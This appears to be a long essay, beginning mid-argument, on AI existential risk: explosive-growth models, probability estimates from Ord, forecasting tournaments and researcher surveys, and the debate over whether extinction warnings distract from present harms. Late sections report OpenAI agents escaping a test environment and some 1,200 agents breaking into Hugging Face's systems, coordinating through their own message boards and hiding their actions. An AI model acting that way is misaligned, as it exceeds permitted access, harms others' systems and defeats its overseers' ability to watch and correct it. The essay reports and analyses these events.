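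Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity has been falling across many fields, which is a likely reason for the slowdown. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 0.32 in Davidson's loop already allows for this result, which people often cite as an objection to explosive growth. Falling research productivity explains why growth would fade with a fixed number of human researchers, but it would stop the AI loop only if a 1% increase in everything money can buy, including AI workers, raised output by less than 0.68%.

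Another way to test the theory is to look for early signs of explosive growth. Davidson describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on American data, including one of whether machines were taking a growing share of national income. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. The results describe the economy in about 2014. Davidson took them as a reason to doubt an explosion before 2040, but gave them little weight for later dates.

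He also had to explain why most economists disagreed with him. In the best survey he could find, every expert was at least 90% sure that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey had shown them only twentieth-century growth figures and had not mentioned AI. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expect if nothing fundamental changes.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

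Tasks that only people can do could hold back the whole economy, as they could hold back research. Davidson points to farming, where further gains stopped mattering much to growth once machines had multiplied the harvest and people had enough to eat.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much growth such a bottleneck would allow. They assumed that AI makes the automated tasks practically free and that everybody moves to the tasks that are left. If f is the share of tasks that only people can do, output rises by a factor of

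f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the economy needs every task. The further ρ is below zero, the less an abundance of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. The table gives the rise in output for two values of ρ, and the longest that the change could take if growth is to average 30% a year.

| Tasks only people can do | Moderate bottleneck (ρ = −1) | Severe bottleneck (ρ = −2) |
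|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 times, over 23 years | 89 times, over 17 years |
| 10% | 100 times, over 18 years | 32 times, over 13 years |
| 25% | 16 times, over 11 years | 8 times, over 8 years |

Even the smallest rise in the table is eightfold. Studies of how easily American businesses replace workers with machines suggest values of ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, so the estimates in the right-hand column are probably too pessimistic. But those studies are about ordinary machines, and nobody has measured how much an economy full of AI would depend on the tasks still left to humans.

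The time limits are the harder condition to meet. If the 32-fold rise took 40 years, growth would average 9% a year, which is exceptionally fast but far below 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that automation could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They added that growth would be fastest near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared.

"Practically free" is also a generous assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, a small addition to the human workforce. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

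Growth therefore depends heavily on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and worked out that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000, not including robots. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its income could grow by 30% a year without any new technology, just by adding machines and AI workers. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the price is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire income. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years.

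Land and energy would also limit growth. Towns and cities cover about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly a thousand times the energy that people use. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that output could rise about a hundredfold before either ran out. Output growing at 30% a year would reach that level in less than 18 years, so these limits would allow explosive growth only for a short time.

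Governments might also ban the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that a ban would last. Their main example was England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the policy. The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to keep a useful technology for itself, and countries that all feared the same technology might cooperate better. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that visible accidents could frighten people into acting.

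Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Yet they put the chance of explosive growth at only about even, assuming that AI comes to do nearly all human work this century. These judgements are compatible because five independent obstacles, each with a 13% chance of blocking explosive growth, would together have about a 50% chance of blocking it. They thought the real obstacles would tend to occur together or not at all, which lowers the combined chance, and they called any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low.

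Their calculations show that anyone who argues that a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth has to say how tight it is, and that many familiar bottlenecks are not tight enough. Their estimate of even odds is much less well supported because, as they acknowledged, they were applying growth models to an economy unlike any the models had described before.

### From one per cent to thirty

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared several forecasts of how AI will affect growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add a total of between 0.93% and 1.56% to American output over ten years. Goldman Sachs expected it to raise world output by 7% over ten years. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh described a scenario in which AI takes 20 years to automate all work and growth reaches 18% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner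 thought growth of 30% a year or more was possible by the end of this decade.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Ten years at this rate multiply output by |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 1950 | 2.07% | 1.23 |
| Acemoglu | 2.19% | 1.24 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.74% | 1.31 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 5.2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 13.8 |

The forecasts differed mostly because they assumed different kinds of AI. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs had in mind AI like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while Korinek, Suh and Aschenbrenner assumed AI that can replace people altogether. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. If AI cut costs by 15% on 5% of all tasks, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75%. That is a reasonable way to value a tool, but the estimate becomes outdated as AI improves, and AI in late 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 could.

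Aschenbrenner's timing looks doubtful for a different reason. World growth would have to rise about tenfold in four years to reach 30% by the end of 2030, and most work in factories, on building sites and in hospitals would have to change just as quickly.

O'Neill and colleagues also include Yudkowsky, who expected no such acceleration before disaster. He thought growth would probably stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds. If he is right, people could not use growth figures to see the disaster coming.

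## 2020 to 2023: putting probabilities on AI and on other threats

Growth models can show how AI might transform the economy, but they don't estimate how likely AI is to end in disaster. Toby Ord estimated this in *The Precipice* (2020), a few months after arguing with MacAskill about the hinge of history. The table gives his best estimates of how likely each threat is to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

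| Threat | Chance |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other known dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

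AI accounts for more than half of the total. Nuclear war comes out a hundred times less likely, partly because survivors might eventually rebuild.

Ord's 10% figure for AI combines two estimates. From surveys of AI researchers, he took roughly even odds that machines able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive within the century. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance that humanity would come through that transition still in charge of its future at 80%, and half of the remaining 20% gives the 10%. The 80% is his own judgement of how hard it will be to align such machines, not the result of a calculation. For someone who accepts it but is certain that the machines will arrive within the century, the risk is 20%.

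Ord warned that each estimate gives only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts AI anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and engineered pandemics anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The ranges overlap, so the table is weak grounds for ranking AI above pandemics. AI would still rank above nuclear war even if both estimates were off by that much. The estimates also assume that people will respond to the dangers to some extent. Ord thought the total would be about one in three if they carried on as usual.

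### The 2022 tournament

Ord's estimates were one person's judgment, and the 2008 survey had polled people at a conference about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute made a larger and more careful attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

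Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out that this suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. It would also be impossible to reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore rewarded accuracy only on questions that would resolve fairly soon. On the distant ones, they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. Careful people with the same evidence should reach similar answers, so the best way to predict those answers ought to be to think hard about the question itself. However, if participants share a bias, this method rewards them for giving biased answers.

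The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each one contained both kinds of people.
4. Each mixed team read another team's written arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The table gives the final medians (the middle answers) for the period up to 2100. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remained. The experts for each cause are specialists in that subject.

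| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely than the other two causes to end humanity. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone, a similar pattern to 2008. The extinction figures are not directly comparable with Ord's, because his 1 in 10 includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

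The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every threat. The gap was widest in percentage points for AI, but widest in relative terms for engineered pathogens, where the experts' extinction estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, five times the superforecasters' figure, so AI specialists were not the only experts with higher estimates.

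Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They thought this result would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they had been seeking support for their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

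That is some evidence of motivated reasoning among those who were worried, but the superforecasters had just as little to lose from being wrong about 2100. Each side also had a legitimate reason to discount the other. People often become experts on existential risk because they already worry about it, and a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices doesn't prove that someone understands AI.

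### What the two sides disagreed about

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, both little changed from the start.

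Both groups put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. Dividing each group's overall risk estimate by that figure gives the risk it saw if such AI is built, which is about 22% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what would happen after such AI was built.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in 2026 fits part of that description. But the participants expected that learning whether such a finding had been made would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

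The sceptics and the worried were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried gave 40%. Such harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected change to come slowly and people to adapt and resist. They also wanted strong evidence before accepting that humanity could be destroyed within a lifetime. The worried thought that machines more capable than people were themselves a reason to expect great danger.

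This was the study's most useful result, although 22 people can't represent everyone who holds either view. If the disagreement comes from different views about how readily the world changes, another benchmark result won't settle it. The sceptics' position is also less reassuring than it seems from their 0.12% estimate, because most of the harm they foresaw falls after the period that estimate covers.

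### What AI researchers expect

The most recent published wave of the main survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. Of the roughly 20,000 people they contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another wave in 2024, whose results were not yet available when Grace wrote it.

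Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also got a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
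| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second question got a higher median than the first, which is inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. But the inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who said 10% or more was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, and this small difference doubled the median because it crossed 50%.

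Wording mattered far more when the questions were about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, those dates should be close together. Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. People asked when the chance would reach 50% said 17 years on average, while people asked for the chance in particular years gave answers that implied 34.

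Headlines reported the results as a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its extinction questions. The headlines did simplify those questions, since three of the four also covered disempowerment and the other asked more generally about "extremely bad" effects. Answers also varied widely around the median. On the first question the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

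A more common suspicion is that worried people were more likely to reply. Grace's invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and only a tenth of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Those who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median answer of 5%. The concern therefore doesn't come from a small group of campaigners. But an answer from someone who has hardly thought about a question is not much of a forecast, and 5% may mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

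O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and asked an open question about what worried them most. They concluded that existential threat was not the main worry. This is compatible with Grace's result, because someone can put the chance of disaster at 5% and still worry more about something they expect to happen. The response rate was 4%, lower than in Grace's survey.

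Opinion may have shifted since 2023. In Grace's survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the two results can't be used to measure the size of any change.

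### Why the numbers are weak evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the number sounds precise but has no data behind it. A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain can check how often it rained on thousands of similar days. Nobody can do that for extinction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on human-level AI either.

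Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts made the better forecast. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by then, and the AI experts gave 97%. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of only 1.03, and if it does, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

People also choose whether to take part, which can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's first question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The tournament had a milder form of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement gives existential risk a high priority, compared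 with 9% of its superforecasters.

Small probabilities are hard to express, too. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's organisers also asked college graduates from the general public about existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than those who did not. Experts may be less affected by such examples, but nobody has shown how much less.

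Estimates of 5% and 0.0001% aren't necessarily equally reasonable. The surveys and the tournament are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, and they show that some people who work on AI are worried. But they are a very poor way to tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

### Wrong about the speed of AI

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

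| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but both were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and members of both groups typically did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule usually works well because most things change slowly, but it would fail badly in the kind of transition that the worried forecasters fear.

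Researchers and later panels made the same mistake. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove a publishable theorem. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

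The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts and their beliefs about long-run risk. The tournament's data therefore don't support the conclusion that people who were wrong about AI's progress must also be wrong about its dangers.

The error also mainly affects one part of the estimate, the chance that powerful AI arrives in time to matter. The sceptics in the 2023 study had already put that at about 90%. If they raised it to 100% and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. Being surprised by an Olympiad medal is no reason to think that a capable machine would want to harm anyone, or that people would fail to stop it.

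But faster progress could raise the other part as well, because it leaves less time to make AI safe and prepare for accidents. In the institute's 2026 study, the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. If the superforecasters of 2022 had assumed slow progress, multiplying their 0.38% extinction figure by five would give about 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. This comparison is rough, because a catastrophe is not the same as extinction and the experts would have to raise their own figure too. The same adjustment would raise the sceptics' figure from 0.12% to only 0.6%, far below the 20% given by the people they had debated for eight weeks.

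## 2023 to 2026: whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, as did specialists in pandemics, nuclear disarmament and climate change.

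David Krueger, the researcher who proposed the statement, wanted a single sentence so that more people could agree on it. It therefore contained no probability, date or policy. It also didn't mention the harms AI was already causing, such as making fraud easier and reproducing social biases, or climate change, although the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed it. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre, said at the time that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too and that societies can manage several risks at once, but many critics thought that societies wouldn't do so in practice.

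### Two charges

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) had made the main objection two months earlier, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They had previously written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. Their statement replied to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals and that it failed to address the harm AI companies and their customers were already doing to people. Their examples included artists whose work companies had taken without payment, migrants facing automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce.

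Gebru and colleagues also thought that such talk misplaces the blame. If a machine is seen as a mind with its own plans, the company that built it seems less responsible for what it does. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. One is that stories of all-powerful AI encourage countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

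The science writer Philip Ball developed the second complaint in October 2026, after researchers at Anthropic had publicly warned of extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of debate. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI know best where it is heading, and that the companies encourage this by presenting their staff as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. He thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities. On that view, even the sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% conceded too much by giving an estimate.

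The critics make two charges, that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms and that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Either could be true without the other, since a sincere warning can still use up attention, and a company can profit from a warning that takes nothing away from other causes. Testing the first charge means measuring what the public, the press and governments focus on. The second requires evidence about who gains from the warnings and whether they would say the same thing if they gained nothing.

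In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published that September, Ball wrote that the Anthropic researchers seemed to be acting in good faith, but he thought their claims were drawing attention away from fraud, sexual images of children, copyright breaches and political deepfakes.

Neither charge is relevant to whether the danger is real. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, in *Nature and the machines*, accused the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. This is a fair complaint about an editorial that told people to stop discussing the subject, but a weaker answer to someone who wants the discussion to continue with less attention.

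### What happens to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first charge on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

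They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

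If extinction stories distract people, the first group should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
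| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by luck alone, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only three effects in the table are clearly different from zero: the two in the first row and the +0.18 in the second. So the only clear effect on concern about immediate harms was an increase.

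The best evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the significance threshold after correction. It would have been worth taking seriously if it had appeared again, but the third study found no such fall. That study was larger and had everyone rate every item, while the second used one item picked at random from each category.

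Participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to capture the difference, or people may discount an outcome they don't really believe in.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about deepfakes. But Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers, since they could rate both highly. Front pages and parliamentary time are limited, so a subject could get less of both even if the public cared about it just as much.

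Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built on extinction had not led to lasting public action, which is another reason to doubt that the subject has captured the public's attention. People find their own deaths hard to think about, and a threat to the whole species gives them nothing to connect to their own lives. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. Because talk of extinction moves so few people, it is unlikely to draw much public attention away from other issues, though legislators and journalists may be easier to persuade.

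### What happens in politics and the press

Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of the distraction argument. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Main reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
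|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives do this in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | There is little sign of it. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 because of its biased and inaccurate pictures. |
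| Politicians legislate for future AI and neglect today's | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. |

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. They also rejected the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity. If a committee plans 20 hours of hearings on AI and spends ten of them on extinction, present harms lose half their time. But if alarm about extinction persuades the committee to hold 40 hours of hearings, and it spends 15 on extinction, present harms get 25 hours, five more than originally planned. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures suggesting that something like this happened in 2023, when interest in AI ethics held steady or grew and organisations working on it continued to receive funding.

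Only the last row of the table directly concerns whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms in government. The California example is useful because the governor had both kinds of bill before him and chose those on present harms. He objected partly that the bill he vetoed overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

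These cases show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The critics' strongest example is the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. Their reply explains the summit's focus but doesn't show that it took no attention from present harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

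There is less evidence about the press. Ball describes interviewers on CNN and the BBC who accepted alarming claims without asking how anyone had arrived at them. He may well be right that the interviews were poor, but a few interviews can't show that stories about fraud or surveillance went unwritten. Counting the stories on each subject before and after a burst of warnings would be a better test.

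Talk of extinction can also draw more attention away from some people's problems than from others'. According to the article that reports the Lords' view, political misinformation was already causing harm in Kenya before large language models, and the wealthy countries where most of the warnings originate are less threatened by such harms. Measurements of concern in the United States and Britain would not detect this difference.

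### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics see the AI industry's warnings of extinction as self-interested advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes this charge most bluntly, describing a pitch in which a technology that could end the human race must also be powerful enough to deserve an enormous share of society's money. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, similarly thinks that apocalyptic ideas help an industry that constantly needs more capital.

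The best documented example is an alarming anecdote about GPT-4's behaviour in the model's system card, a document in which OpenAI described how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. OpenAI published the card voluntarily, though readers could easily mistake it for a legally required safety warning, like the list of side effects in a drug advertisement. Leaving out this help made the model look more dangerous and more capable, but that doesn't prove anyone intended the effect.

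Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, doesn't think it matters what the executives believe. She finds it suspicious that several of them called for slower development in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But more than three years after the 2023 statement, people were organising against present harms in large numbers, which is hard to explain if talk of extinction had distracted them, as she argues. She also mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. If the warnings were a sales pitch, they ought to have raised share prices, though a few days of prices are very weak evidence.

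Companies don't always act as if frightening people were good for business. In 2024, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Perhaps a company wants the public to hear about dangers that make its product sound powerful, but not about those that make the company sound careless. That would fit both the system card and the agreements, but it is a narrower charge than the claim that the industry invented the danger to sell its products.

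The broader claim doesn't fit the history. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about extinction before any of today's leading AI companies had a product to sell. Many of those who signed the 2023 statement had no stake in these companies. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball's version fits the history better, since he says only that the industry has exploited old stories about intelligent machines and has come to believe its own stories.

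Critics have a stronger case when they ask who gets the blame. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who saw the incident as a case of poor security at the company. She pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been watching.

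Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, found the same incident much more frightening. Some 1,200 agents had used message boards they set up themselves to coordinate the attack, then tried to hide what they had done. But he too wanted governments to regulate the companies aggressively. Someone can fear what an AI might do and still blame the people who built it, and in this case the break-in required both carelessness and capable agents. A law that made companies secure their test environments would satisfy both Mitchell and Futrelle.

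### Small harms that add up

Both sides of this argument usually assume that present harms and existential risks are separate. Hinton said in 2023 that his worries differed from Gebru's because hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this division is a mistake.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

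Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and governments watch everybody. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of this kills off humanity. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into large wars.

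The crucial assumption is that the harms make one another worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing after a blackout on that scale, and that five of its systems are in poor shape. If each adds one percentage point, the chance rises to 6%. If each doubles the chance, it rises to 32%, and repairing any one of the five would halve it. In the second case, work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh expects the harms to amplify one another, as when one power station fails and overloads the next, but she does not estimate how strongly. She proposes computer simulations as a next step.

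She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, since survivors might rebuild, as Ord thought they might after a nuclear war. Her scenario is a convincing route to global catastrophe but a less certain one to existential catastrophe.

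Even so, it weakens the assumption behind the quarrel over distraction. If harms can accumulate in this way, some of what Gebru and colleagues complained about could ruin humanity's future, and people who fear for that future have a reason to work on it now. Brauner and Chan similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, in August 2023, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared a statement on AI harms that Gebru had also signed, said her working group wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future hazards.

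The overlap has limits. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and separate bodies to watch for accumulating harm in each part of society, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could spread between banks. These would be different institutions with different staff. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to stop a hostile superintelligence. Anyone with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

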